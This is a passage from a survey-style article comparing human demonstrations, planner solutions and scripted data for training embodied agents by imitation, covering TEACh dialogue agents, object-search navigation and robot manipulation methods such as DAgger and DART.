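Min and colleagues attribute E.T.'s drop in success to copied errors and a poor grasp of the overall goal. But the greater length of the tasks would be enough to cause it. The training data contain about 3.7 segments per session. If E.T. had to complete that many in a row, each with an independent 7.8 per cent chance of success, it would finish fewer than one session in 10,000. Both agents did better than this calculation predicts, presumably because some sessions are easy throughout. FILM's smaller relative drop is evidence that its design is better for long tasks, but it doesn't show that human mistakes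 caused E.T.'s failures.

### Should agents avoid imitation?

Min and colleagues conclude that, as a first step, "imitation learning should be avoided". Their counts show that cloning individual actions worked badly on TEACh, but not how much of this was due to the demonstrations and how much to the agent's design.

FILM's lack of no-ops is weak evidence about how it learned, because its actions come from a fixed routine. Nothing in a routine that plans a path to the sink and puts the mug there would make it pick the mug up again. The clone may not have been trained only on human demonstrations either. The E.T. success rates in the comparison, 10.2 per cent in seen rooms and 7.8 per cent in unseen ones, match those of versions that Padmakumar and colleagues first trained on ALFRED's planner-made demonstrations. A fair test would train the same agent on both kinds of demonstration for the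 same task, as researchers have done with Vision-and-Dialog Navigation, an earlier dataset about navigating buildings.

Symbiote also learns by imitation. Its language component was trained on TEACh's human sessions, with supervised learning, to predict the next subgoal people pursued, such as "pickup" followed by the name of an object. Symbiote doesn't copy people's individual movements, and its low rate of no-ops is evidence that this helps.

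An agent that copies people's subgoals can still copy some of their faults, such as picking up a saltshaker the task doesn't require. Symbiote handled unrelated objects in 30.6 per cent of tasks, more often than either the clone or the people. It may have copied irrelevant choices or misunderstood the dialogue, but we can't tell which from the count alone. FILM, which is also modular, had a rate of 12.1 per cent, so a modular design alone does not produce the problem.

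Removing the no-ops also improved success less than one might expect. Symbiote completed 10.1 per cent of EDH tasks and FILM 10.2 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for E.T. Other failures must have mattered more, and one of them affected all three agents.

Min and colleagues measured whether the agent needed the answer to a question like "Where is the fork?" by checking whether the person had taken a relevant object from a closed container, such as a cabinet. By this measure, the agent needed the answer in about a quarter of the tasks. The agents sometimes succeeded in these tasks by using another fork in plain view, but none completed a task by using the answer. The modular agents failed at this as completely as the clone did, so the result is not specific to imitation.

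Gella and colleagues labelled each utterance in the dialogue as a question, an instruction, an object location and so on, but this raised the success of the clone, E.T., on EDH by at most 2 points. They suspected that navigation errors were hiding some of the benefit.

Experiments with another agent, DANLI, support that suspicion. *DANLI* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the original E.T. with a version that first chooses a destination, such as "go to the mug", and leaves the movements to a second network. It also tested this version with a navigator that had access to the destination's true location. On the paper's EDH test, the original completed 7.4 per cent of tasks, the two-level version 10.0 per cent, and the version with the informed navigator 12.3 per cent. DANLI itself completed 16.7 per cent. Better navigation therefore closed about half of the gap between the original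 E.T. and DANLI, while all three versions of E.T. still learned by copying people.

### Copying the goals and planning the steps

DANLI uses imitation only to decide what to achieve. A language model learns from the human sessions to predict subgoals, which are states such as "the mug is clean". A planner then plans actions to reach each state, based on what the agent has seen so far. ALFRED's demonstrations also came from a planner, but that planner had full knowledge of the room. DANLI's planner runs during the task and has only the agent's incomplete map, so the agent has to search for anything missing from it.

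A no-op leaves the room as it was, so a list of states to reach rarely needs to include one. About 26 per cent of the runs DANLI completed were shorter than the person's. But an agent can evidently benefit from knowing what someone did without repeating it. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the record of what the person had already done, DANLI's accuracy in naming each subgoal's object fell from 81 to 71 per cent.

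Finding hidden objects remained difficult for DANLI, which succeeded in 3.7 per cent of sessions that required a search, compared with 17.3 per cent overall. Without retraining, it completed 8.0 per cent of TfD tasks, well ahead of E.T. and *JARVIS* (2022), which also combines a language model with a map. *Multimodal Contextualized Plan Prediction for Embodied Task Completion* (2023) likewise predicts only the object interactions and uses a hand-written module to move the robot into position.

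### Agents that no longer copy the Follower

Since 2023, the largest gains on TfD have come from general-purpose language models that read the dialogue and write a plan. HELPER (2023) gives GPT-4 a memory of worked examples, and MSI (2024) adds lessons from the agent's own earlier runs. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o without any training on TEACh's demonstrations.

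| Agent | What it learned from | TfD success, unseen rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. (2021) | People's individual actions | 0.5 |
| FILM (2022) | Dialogues matched to tasks | 2.9 |
| DANLI (2022) | People's subgoals | 8.0 |
| HELPER (2023) | Example plans in a memory | 13.7 |
| MSI (2024) | Example plans and its own runs | 14.5 |
| Farag and colleagues' agent (2025) | Nothing from TEACh; instructions in a prompt | 31.2 |

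The last score is not directly comparable with the others because the agent got its information about objects from the simulator and did not have to recognise them from images. When Farag and colleagues gave HELPER the same information, its success in seen rooms rose from 12.2 to 17.1 per cent, still well below their own agent's 36.5 per cent. They advise caution about this comparison too, because the two systems use different routines for moving the robot.

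A cleaner comparison uses the same initial plans and movement routine with and without their error-recovery procedure, which raised success in unseen rooms from 22.1 to 31.2 per cent. When a step fails, the language model first judges whether the step matters. If the agent cannot wash a mug that is already clean, it should move on. If the step does matter, the model looks for a missing precondition, such as holding a knife before slicing, and then for a workaround. The model makes these judgements, which the looping clone lacked, without access to the Followers' actions.

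A final stage reviews the whole task if the plan finishes without success. This stage relies on knowing that the plan failed, which a robot in a real kitchen would not always know. Without this stage, the success rate in seen rooms fell from 36.5 to 32.0 per cent.

This agent also used what the Commander said. If the Commander says that the potato is in the fridge, the language model records the location, and the agent looks there when it cannot see a potato. Removing this step lowered success in seen rooms from 36.5 to 31.5 per cent. This shows that an agent can benefit from locations given in the dialogue, but it does not repeat the earlier test, because Farag and colleagues do not separate answers to questions from information that the Commander volunteered.

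The benefit might be smaller in a real home. TEACh's conversations came from real people, but its objects are scattered at random, so a potato can turn up in the garbage bin and common sense about kitchens is little help in finding it. The scoring can be just as unnatural. When the agent could not find lettuce for a salad, it suggested apples. A person might accept that substitution, but it doesn't count in the test.

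Farag and colleagues chose TfD over EDH because EDH penalises an agent for not repeating a person's incidental changes. Min and colleagues had raised the same objection three years earlier. Farag and colleagues' agent takes instructions from the human dialogue but does not copy the Follower's movements.

*Functional Cache Grafting* (Chun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes TEACh among its benchmarks for an agent that writes short programs to control a robot. The agent stores functions only from its own successful programs and reuses them for later tasks. Averaged over several benchmarks, this raised success by 18.31 per cent over an earlier method of reusing stored computation, and the agent produced its programs 2.3 times as fast.

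## Which teaches an agent more on the same task, human behaviour or a planner's solution?

In direct comparisons, agents that have to search an unfamiliar building without directions have learned more from human behaviour than from a planner's shortest routes. The planner is given the target's location, so its routes contain no examples of searching. However, in one large experiment an agent trained on shortest routes alone searched capably, so it is less clear how much this matters. When the agent can read directions, or when the demonstrating program has to ask for information as a person would, agents have sometimes learned more from programs than from people.

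### Finding a room with the help of a dialogue

In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (2019), Thomason, Murray and colleagues recorded 2,050 dialogues between pairs of crowdworkers in simulated copies of 83 real houses. Each pair received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", although several rooms contained one. One worker, the Navigator, moved through the house in steps of about 2.25 metres, from one camera position to the next, and could stop to ask questions. The other, the Oracle, shared the Navigator's view and could also watch an animation of the next five steps of the shortest route, which a planner had computed. The Oracle then described the way in ordinary language. Navigators took 25 steps per dialogue on average, compared with 17 for the planner.

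Thomason and colleagues divided the dialogues into 7,415 tasks, one for each stretch of walking between questions. The agent starts where the Navigator stood, reads the dialogue so far and tries to get closer to the goal. Its score is how many metres closer it gets.

Each task comes with two paths to learn from. The planner's path is the one shown to the Oracle and never exceeds five steps. The human path is the one the Navigator took next, which averages 6.6 steps and can be as long as 40. Thomason and colleagues also tried a mixed rule, which uses the human path if it passes through the planner's end point and the planner's path otherwise. For example, if the planner's five steps end at the kitchen door, the agent learns from a Navigator who goes through that door into the pantry, but learns from the planner if the Navigator turns off into a bedroom.

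Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with a different network in *Vision-Dialog Navigation by Exploring Cross-modal Memory*. The table gives average progress, in metres, in test houses that were not in the training data. The "perfect follower" is a program that walks straight to the end point of the given path, so its score measures how good the end points are.

| Paths used for training | Perfect follower | Thomason and colleagues' agent | Zhu and colleagues' agent |
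|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 8.06 | 1.25 | 2.69 |
| Human | 8.48 | 2.11 | 2.26 |
| Mixed | 9.76 | 2.35 | 2.95 |

In the original experiment, the agent trained on human paths made about 70 per cent more progress than the one trained on the planner's paths. Neither agent, however, copied the way people walked. During training, the agent chose its own moves, and the correct answer at each step was the next move on the shortest route from its current position to the end point. The human paths therefore supplied only the destination, and a planner supplied the route in all three cases. Unlike in ordinary behaviour cloning, the agent also received corrections in places it had reached by mistake.

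The three conditions also differed in how far the agent could go. The planner's path stopped after five steps even if the goal was much further away, whereas Navigators often continued past the point the Oracle described. Thomason and colleagues also limited agents trained on planner paths to 20 actions per run, including turns, and gave the others 60. This longer limit may explain some of the advantage of human paths.

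The perfect follower's scores show why the mixed rule helps. On average, human end points were only about 0.4 metres closer to the goal than the planner's, because some Navigators walked away from the goal. The mixed rule replaces many of those walks with the planner's path but keeps the human paths that continued past the planner's end point. Its end points were 1.3 metres closer to the goal than the human end points.

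Zhu and colleagues' network did better in unfamiliar houses when trained on the planner's paths, but better in familiar houses when trained on human paths, by 6.14 metres to 5.47. One possible reason for the planner's advantage in unfamiliar houses is that this agent chooses its next position directly from a panoramic view, so it doesn't use actions to turn. It may also understand the dialogue better because it has a separate memory for earlier exchanges. The Oracle's answer describes the planner's next steps, so an agent that understands the answer can often work out where the planner's path ends, but the answer contains much less information about where the Navigator went after receiving it.

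A result from the original experiment supports the second explanation. When Thomason and colleagues removed the images and left only the dialogue, planner paths led to more progress than human paths, 1.51 metres compared with 1.20. With images and no dialogue, human paths led to more progress, 1.56 metres compared with 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues describe the mixed rule slightly differently, saying the human path must end where the planner's does. Training uses only the end point, so this rule, taken literally, would make the mixed condition identical to the planner condition. They probably used the original rule.

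Shrivastava, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) report in *VISITRON* that, in work on this dataset, agents typically do best when trained on mixed paths, second best on planner paths and worst on human paths. They still trained their own agent on human paths, to establish a lower bound on its performance. The original finding that human paths beat the planner's has therefore not held up well, but the advantage of filtering the human paths has.

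### Searching for an object without directions

In object search, the agent receives only the name of an object, such as "chair", and has 500 steps to find one in an unfamiliar house and stop within a metre of it. For *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) collected 80,000 searches by having crowdworkers control a virtual robot through a web browser. The searches cost about $50,000, or 62 cents each, compared with $24 for a session in TEACh.

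People searched thoroughly but inefficiently. They found the object in 93.7 per cent of test searches, and in those the shortest route averaged about 45 per cent of the length of the route they took. Their training demonstrations averaged 243 steps, compared with 67 for a planner that went straight to the nearest target. To compare similar amounts of data, Ramrakhya and colleagues used 35,000 human searches and 114,000 shortest routes.

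The agent trained on human searches succeeded in 31.6 per cent of tests in new houses, compared with 4.4 per cent for the agent trained on shortest routes. Training on 70,000 human searches raised success to 35.4 per cent, slightly above the rate of the best earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

The two clones also behaved differently. In a sample of 300 runs for each, Ramrakhya and colleagues found that the clone trained on human demonstrations searched exhaustively in 55 per cent of runs and peeked into rooms in 20 per cent, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the clone trained on the planner's solutions. The human-trained clone also stood still and looked around, as people do.

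They found a similar gap on a task that required finding an object, picking it up and placing it somewhere else. In familiar houses with the objects in new positions, agents trained on 9,500 human demonstrations succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time, and agents trained on 25,700 shortest routes succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time. In new houses, the success rates were 8.3 and 0.2 per cent.

These results leave open whether the agent needed human demonstrations or just demonstrations that included searching. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, tested this by adding a frontier exploration program, which searches without knowing where the target is. It explores the house systematically, builds a map and takes the shortest path to the target once it recognises it. Each of the three training sets contained about 12 million steps.

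| Demonstrations | Number | Success after cloning (%) | Success after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 240,000 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| Frontier exploration | 70,000 | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| Human searches | 77,000 | 64.1 | 66.1 |

Replacing shortest routes with systematic exploration raised success by 38.5 points without any human demonstrations. That is about two thirds of the difference between shortest routes and human searches. The remaining 19 points may come from people's knowledge of homes, since people look for a bed in the bedrooms, while the exploration program covers the house regardless of the target. More exploration data did not close this gap, as Ramrakhya and colleagues tried up to 150,000 exploration demonstrations and success stopped improving after 70,000.

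The last column comes from a separate test of whether reinforcement learning can make up for poor demonstrations. To make the starting points comparable, Ramrakhya and colleagues chose versions of the three clones that each succeeded about 48 per cent of the time on a sample of training tasks. Each clone then practised with a reward only for finding the object.

The agent that began with shortest routes became very successful in its training houses but reached a success rate of only 43.6 per cent in new ones. It did worse than the agent that began with human demonstrations even on a set of tests chosen to favour it. The set left out every test that the clone of people had passed, so that clone started at 0 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the clone of shortest routes. After reinforcement learning, the agent that began with human demonstrations passed 57.2 per cent of these tests and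 the other passed 34.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore helped both agents a great deal, but their results still depended on what they had first imitated.

### Why a planner that knows the answer can be a poor teacher

Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute the failure of shortest routes to an "imitation gap", meaning that the demonstrator acts on information the learner doesn't have. To see what the learner picks up instead, let *s* be the full state of the house, including the target's location, and let *o* be everything the learner has observed so far. Given unlimited data, behaviour cloning learns the planner's average behaviour over all the houses that look the same to the learner:

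π_clone(*a*|*o*) = Σ_s P(*s*|*o*) π_planner(*a*|*s*).

Suppose an agent is in a hall and has to find a mug. The mug is in the kitchen in 50 per cent of houses, in the office in 30 per cent and in the bedroom in 20 per cent. The planner always walks straight to the correct room, so an agent trained to imitate it learns to choose each room with those same probabilities.

A sensible searcher would try the kitchen first, then the office and then the bedroom. On average, it would enter

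0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 rooms.

A clone that samples from the learned probabilities, and has no memory of where it has been, returns to the hall after each wrong room and chooses again. If the mug is in a room that it chooses with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Over all houses, that comes to

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3⅓ + 0.2 × 5 = 3 rooms.

A clone that always takes the most likely action keeps going back to the kitchen, so in half the houses it never finds the mug. The planner made no mistakes in its demonstrations, but both clones search badly.

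The clone also fails to learn how to get information. If someone in the hall knew where the mug was, the agent could ask and go directly to the correct room. The planner already knows the location, so it never asks, and the clone learns never to ask. The clone also has no examples of glancing into a room and moving on. More demonstrations from the same planner would not help, because none of them would contain a question or a glance.

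The crowdworkers in *Habitat-Web* had no such advantage over the agent. They saw only the view from the robot's camera, while the agent also received depth measurements and its own position. The agent had access to everything they based their choices on except their memory of the search and their general knowledge of homes. In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, the Oracle's answers give the agent some of the planner's knowledge, which may be why planner paths worked better there than in object search.

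The 48 per cent success rate on training tasks, compared with only 6.4 per cent for the same kind of clone in new houses, is further evidence that missing information is the problem. The furniture never moves in the scanned training houses, so a network can memorise where the beds are and use this in place of the planner's map. In the pick-and-place task, the objects changed position between runs, and the clone of shortest routes failed even in familiar houses. That task is also harder in other ways, so the two results are not directly comparable.

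### How one agent learned to search from shortest routes

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) obtained much better results from a planner. Their agent, whose name stands for "Shortest Path Oracle Clone", trained in computer-generated houses using two ordinary cameras, with no map and no human demonstrations. After learning from 100,000 shortest routes, it found the target in 57.0 per cent of tests in new simulated houses. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same image encoder, the network that turns camera images into numbers, reached 36.5 per cent. In a real building, without further training, a version of SPOC trained on four tasks succeeded in 50 per cent of its object searches.

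SPOC peeked into rooms and turned back from dead ends, although Ehsani and colleagues say its training data contained no examples of this. The averaging formula may explain this behaviour. A planner that starts in a room without the target leaves immediately, so the recordings show how to leave such a room. SPOC also samples its actions, so it can choose differently when it returns to a hall. Its memory of the whole run could also help it avoid rooms it has already visited, though no demonstration shows memory being used this way.

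Ehsani and colleagues varied the training to see what mattered. In the table, the agent trained only on object search scored 57.0, and the version trained on four tasks scored 55.0. With about 200 tests per task, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

| What they varied | Object-search success (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of training routes | 1,000: 19.0; 10,000: 39.0; 100,000: 57.0 |
| Number of houses, with 100,000 routes in total | 100: 43.5; 10,000: 57.0 |
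| Steps of history used in training | 10: 34.0; 50: 40.5; 100: 55.0 |
| Image encoder | CLIP ResNet-50: 19.6; DINOv2: 47.5; SigLIP: 55.0 |
| Network that chooses actions | Recurrent: 44.7; transformer: 55.0 |
| Help with recognising the target | None: 55.0; simulator marks it in the image: 85.0 |

*SPOC* suggests that earlier studies may have failed with shortest routes because they used too few houses. This is plausible, because an agent that sees the same 100 houses a thousand times each can predict the planner's route by memorising the floor plans, which doesn't help in a new house. But house diversity can't be the whole explanation, because *PIRLNav* used 120 houses and *SPOC* still reached 43.5 per cent with 100.

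The image encoder made a larger difference. An agent that can recognise a mug across the room has some of the planner's information, so what it sees helps explain the planner's route. Better recognition therefore narrows the imitation gap and helps the agent notice the target at the end. When the simulator marked the target in the image, success rose by 30 points, but the share of rooms visited rose only from 56 to 59 per cent. SPOC thus failed more often because it didn't recognise the target than because it searched too little.

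Memory also mattered. Extending the history used in training from 10 to 100 steps added 21 points, and replacing the recurrent network with a transformer, which can access each earlier step directly, added about 10. Both earlier studies used recurrent networks. Later reinforcement learning cannot explain SPOC's success, because SPOC used none.

Even the weakest versions of SPOC in the table did better than the agents trained to imitate shortest routes in the earlier studies. Differences between the tests may explain some of this gap. SPOC's houses had one to eight rooms, while the earlier studies used scans of real buildings, and 21 per cent of the failures of *PIRLNav*'s best agent came from not reaching another floor. The simulators and target objects also differed.

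Demonstrations that include searching had different effects in different studies. In *PIRLNav*, these demonstrations raised success from 6.4 to 44.9 per cent. When Ehsani and colleagues trained SPOC on demonstrations from a planner that explored until the target came into view, success was 46.5 per cent, about 10 points lower than with shortest routes. SPOC may already have been searching enough without such examples, since it visited 51.5 per cent of the rooms when trained on shortest routes and 47.7 per cent when trained on exploration.

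SPOC's results show that training on shortest routes can be sufficient, but not that it is better than training on human demonstrations, because Ehsani and colleagues compared SPOC with reinforcement learning and with another planner, not with the same network trained on people's searches. They chose a planner largely because human demonstrations are expensive, and their results make that a reasonable choice where a simulator can generate thousands of houses. With around a hundred scanned houses and a weaker network, human searches were clearly the better training data.

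### Booking a restaurant by text

In text dialogue, a program was easier to copy than human demonstrators. Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues trained agents to choose a booking system's next move, such as asking what food the user wants or giving an address, in *Few-Shot Structured Policy Learning for Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Dialogues* (2023). The human demonstrations came from MultiWOZ, where one crowdworker played the system and another played the user. The simulated demonstrations came from ConvLab, a software toolkit where a hand-written program serves a simulated user.

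The best networks applied what they learned about one item, such as price, to the others. They succeeded in more than 80 per cent of test dialogues after training on 50 simulated ones. Human dialogues led to lower success and required more data. In a test with shorter training, 100 simulated dialogues were enough for the networks to pass 80 per cent, while the same networks passed 50 per cent with human dialogues. Using human dialogues reduced success more for booking than for finding information.

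Unlike the planner, the program in this experiment didn't know the answer. A booking system has to ask for the user's preferences before it can make an offer, so the program's dialogues are repetitive but include the questions a clone needs to learn. Cordier and colleagues suggest that the human dialogues were harder to learn from because people use many different strategies, which fits the theory that a clone needs more recordings of a variable demonstrator than of a consistent one.

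Their other explanation is that the test favoured the program. The agents talked to ConvLab's simulated user, and the hand-written program is nearly optimal by ConvLab's scoring. A dialogue counted as a success only if the agent supplied all the requested information and any booking met all the user's constraints. An agent that learned from people could score lower because of habits that suit a human customer but not the simulated one.

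Labelling errors may also have contributed. The program's moves are already in the form the agent has to learn, but someone had to label the human moves in MultiWOZ, and other researchers have released several corrected versions of those labels.

If the gap comes mainly from people's varied strategies, enough additional human dialogues should close most of it. If it comes from the scoring, the gap should persist with more data but shrink when real users judge the agents.

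## Which kind of demonstration makes an agent more robust?

Agents get better at recovering from their own errors when they train on examples of a competent demonstrator getting out of trouble. Flawless demonstrations contain few such examples. Ordinary human recordings contain more, but they also include the mistakes that led to the trouble, which a behaviour clone learns too. Two well-tested methods avoid this problem by letting the learner or a random disturbance cause the trouble, then recording how a good demonstrator responds.

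Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, define robustness as "maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes". At least three different tests fit that definition:

- **Recovery.** The agent makes an error in a familiar setting and has to finish the task anyway.
- **New environments.** The agent works in rooms or with objects that were absent from its training data.
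- **Unusual or unclear human input.** Someone gives the agent a vague, incomplete or oddly phrased request.

Data that help with one test may not help with another. The robot experiments below mostly concern recovery, and none of them varied what people asked for. The most direct evidence on new environments is still the comparison of human searches with shortest routes. The closest thing to a test of unusual input is VizWiz, where models built for sighted crowdworkers' questions did poorly on questions from blind people. That result favours authentic data, at least for the language an agent must understand.

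### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an agent trained to copy a person's driving in a racing game whose track floats in space. The agent kept falling off, and more laps from the same driver didn't help because they were all too similar to show how to get back from the edge. In a Mario game, a near-optimal planner was no better as a teacher. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the agent trained to copy it had no example of what to do when pressed against one, and often got stuck there.

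Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is a test of recovery as well as a training method:

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy does the task itself, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. A new policy learns from all the pairs collected so far, old and new.
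5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The situations come from the learner and the actions from the expert. If the policy walks Mario into a pipe, the dataset gains an example of how to get past a pipe at close range, not of walking into one.

With one lap of driving per round, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. A policy from an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger policies travelled an average of 2,980 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose slightly to 3,030 when the planner shared control in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the planner's help, the first policies spent too long stuck in one place and filled the dataset with near-copies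 of the same situation.

DAgger comes with a guarantee. Ignoring a constant, the policy's extra cost compared with the expert is at most

*u* × T × ε,

where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. The quantity *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 50 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the bound is 1 if *u* is 2. If *u* is 50, the bound is 25, the same as the worst case for ordinary cloning. DAgger therefore helps most with errors that the expert knows how to undo. An expert can steer back from the edge of a road, but no correction will mend a dropped glass.

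### Disturbing the expert instead

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) point out in *DART* that DAgger's corrections can be tedious to supply, that a half-trained robot may reach dangerous situations, and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. Their alternative leaves the expert in control but disturbs the expert's commands, much as a passenger might nudge a driver's steering wheel, so the recordings show how the expert corrects the resulting errors.

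The procedure has five steps:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and a first policy learns from them.
2. The program compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded situations.
3. It sets the random disturbance to resemble those differences, scaled to the error it expects from the final policy.
4. The expert demonstrates again while the program adds the disturbance to each command.
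5. A new policy learns from all the demonstrations.

In step 3, the program estimates the disturbance's covariance, which describes how large the errors are and which controls they affect together:

Σ = average of (*a*_policy − *a*_expert)(*a*_policy − *a*_expert)ᵀ.

If the policy's errors are mostly sideways, the disturbances will be too. The training label is always the command the expert intended, without the disturbance, so the policy trains on the situations that errors lead to without learning to make those errors.

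In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger, and for a humanoid body it needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, DART's disturbance lowered the expert's score by 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran scored more than 80 per cent below the expert. A fixed disturbance of equal size in every direction worked badly.

Laskey and colleagues also tested DART with four people, who taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations. Success rose from 49 per cent with ordinary cloning to 79 per cent when 30 of the 40 demonstrations included disturbances. Doubling the variance of the disturbance reduced success to 72 per cent, perhaps because people found the larger disturbances too hard to correct. Four teachers is a small sample, but the gain didn't come from extra data.

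### When the mistakes are the demonstrator's own

A person who drops a mug and picks it up again also demonstrates a recovery. But the clone is trained to copy every action in the recording, including the drop. Such recordings help overall only if the clone gains more from the recoveries than it loses by copying the errors.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents datasets suitable for a comparison, now known as robomimic. For one dataset, an experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control. A second contains 50 demonstrations from each of six operators: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The table gives success rates for fitting a square nut onto a rod. The clone with memory uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

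| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Clone without memory (%) | Clone with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Two inexperienced and two experienced | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| All six | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| One proficient operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

These tests used the same task as the training, so they measured ordinary success, which depends only partly on recovery. Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' lowered success by 12 points for the clone without memory. It raised success by about 7 points for the clone with memory, although results varied by about 6 points between training runs. For both clones, 200 demonstrations from one proficient person led to higher success than 300 from the mixed group.

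Memory probably helped because people differ in method as well as skill. If one operator grips the nut by the handle and another by the rim, the last few movements can indicate which operator's method the clone is following. This would explain why memory added 25 points with the six operators but only 5 with the single one.

A policy also needs to be able to represent several good actions for the same situation. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single action tends to learn their average, which leads straight into the obstacle. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced a policy that could represent several alternatives with one that could not, the success rate on a two-armed task learned from the six operators fell by 58 per cent in relative terms.

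Adding a reward for success to the recordings doesn't always produce a better agent. BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, learns from fixed recordings with such a reward. On a task of moving a can between bins, it succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time when the recordings came from partly trained programs, compared with 64.7 per cent for the clone without memory. When the recordings came from the six people, BCQ succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time and the clone 86.0 per cent. Human data therefore seem to be difficult to learn from in ways that machine-generated mistakes don't reproduce.

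### Consistent actions, varied situations

DART and careless demonstrators both widen the range of situations in the data, but they affect the recorded actions differently. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, separated the two effects by adding random noise to scripted demonstrations. In one version, the noise came from the environment, so the recorded action was still right for the situation. In the other, the noise was in the demonstrator's actions. They matched the amounts of noise so that both versions covered the same range of situations.

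Noise from the environment improved the clones up to a point. With small datasets, it brought success close to what larger datasets achieved. In the nut task, too much of it lowered success, apparently because the recordings then covered each situation too sparsely. Noise in the actions was only moderately worse when data were plentiful (1,000 demonstrations for a simple navigation task or 200 for the nut task), but much worse with 10 or 50 demonstrations.

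The difference is consistent with simple averaging. If a demonstrator's errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, a clone that averages *n* recordings of a situation has a typical error √*n* times smaller than the demonstrator's. The clone's error is about a third of the demonstrator's with ten recordings and about 3 per cent with a thousand.

These experiments also added noise during testing, so they test recovery from disturbances fairly directly. They support Belkhale and colleagues' main advice, which is to seek consistent actions and not to sacrifice that consistency for more varied situations. DART satisfies both parts of this advice, because the expert intends the same action in a given situation however much noise the program adds.

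The evidence from real people is weaker. Belkhale and colleagues measured how much actions varied across similar situations in the robomimic recordings, and trained their own behavior-cloning agents on those recordings.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Nut task success (%) | Can task success (%) | Action variance, nut task | Average steps, nut task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient operator | 200 | 58 | 96 | 0.073 | 150 |
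| Two experienced | 100 | 36 | 56 | 0.062 | 190 |
| Two adequate | 100 | 12 | 40 | 0.099 | 250 |
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 2 | 22 | 0.061 | 350 |

Success falls steadily as demonstrations get longer, but it doesn't follow action variance. The inexperienced pair's demonstrations had the lowest variance and produced by far the worst clone. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure, which is calculated at single steps, missed large differences in strategy, such as gripping different parts of the nut. They may be right, but then the human data don't yet show that inconsistency was the cause. The proficient operator also supplied twice as many demonstrations as each of the other groups.

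### How beginners stray from a task

Researchers often simulate a poor demonstrator by adding random errors to an expert's actions. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstration Sidetracks* that real beginners behave differently. They recruited 40 passers-by in a university building to pick up a jar with a robot arm and pour a topping onto ice cream. Each person could practise for up to three minutes before making one attempt, and 33 succeeded.

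Robot experts went through the recordings and marked four kinds of "sidetrack":

- exploration, such as trying out several controls in ways that don't advance the task
- mistakes, which contribute nothing or do harm
- pauses of at least a second
- alignment, meaning back-and-forth movements that leave the arm better placed

The average participant made about 14 sidetracks, which together took up about 48 per cent of the recorded time. Alignment clustered around the jars and the cup, where precision matters. People used only one control at a time in 75 per cent of the recorded steps, which suggests that the game controller shaped how they moved.

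Fang and colleagues report that sidetracks were more common when the task moved from one part to the next, with 59 per cent of mistakes falling within four seconds of such a change. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because an average run lasted about 84 seconds and a complete one had six changes. If the window includes four seconds both before and after each change, the six windows together cover more than half of the run.

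The study trained no policies, so it didn't test robustness, but it suggests that throwing out everything inefficient would be a mistake. Alignment shows how to correct a slightly wrong position, which an expert's smooth approach doesn't show. A pause is less useful and may even be harmful, because a cloned policy with no memory can get stuck in it.

### Why unlimited data may not be enough

If random errors were the only reason human data is hard to learn from, enough recordings should solve the problem. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this with scripts that move a simulated robot arm in a human-like way. The arm moves smoothly, commits to one of several grasps and strategies, and occasionally makes mistakes and recovers from them. The simulator produces up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can train on new demonstrations indefinitely.

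Even so, policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed on the two tasks in this test, while those that chose 25 actions at once (half a second of control) and carried them all out before the next observation did well. This technique, called action chunking, also reduced drift in the simulations of continuous control.

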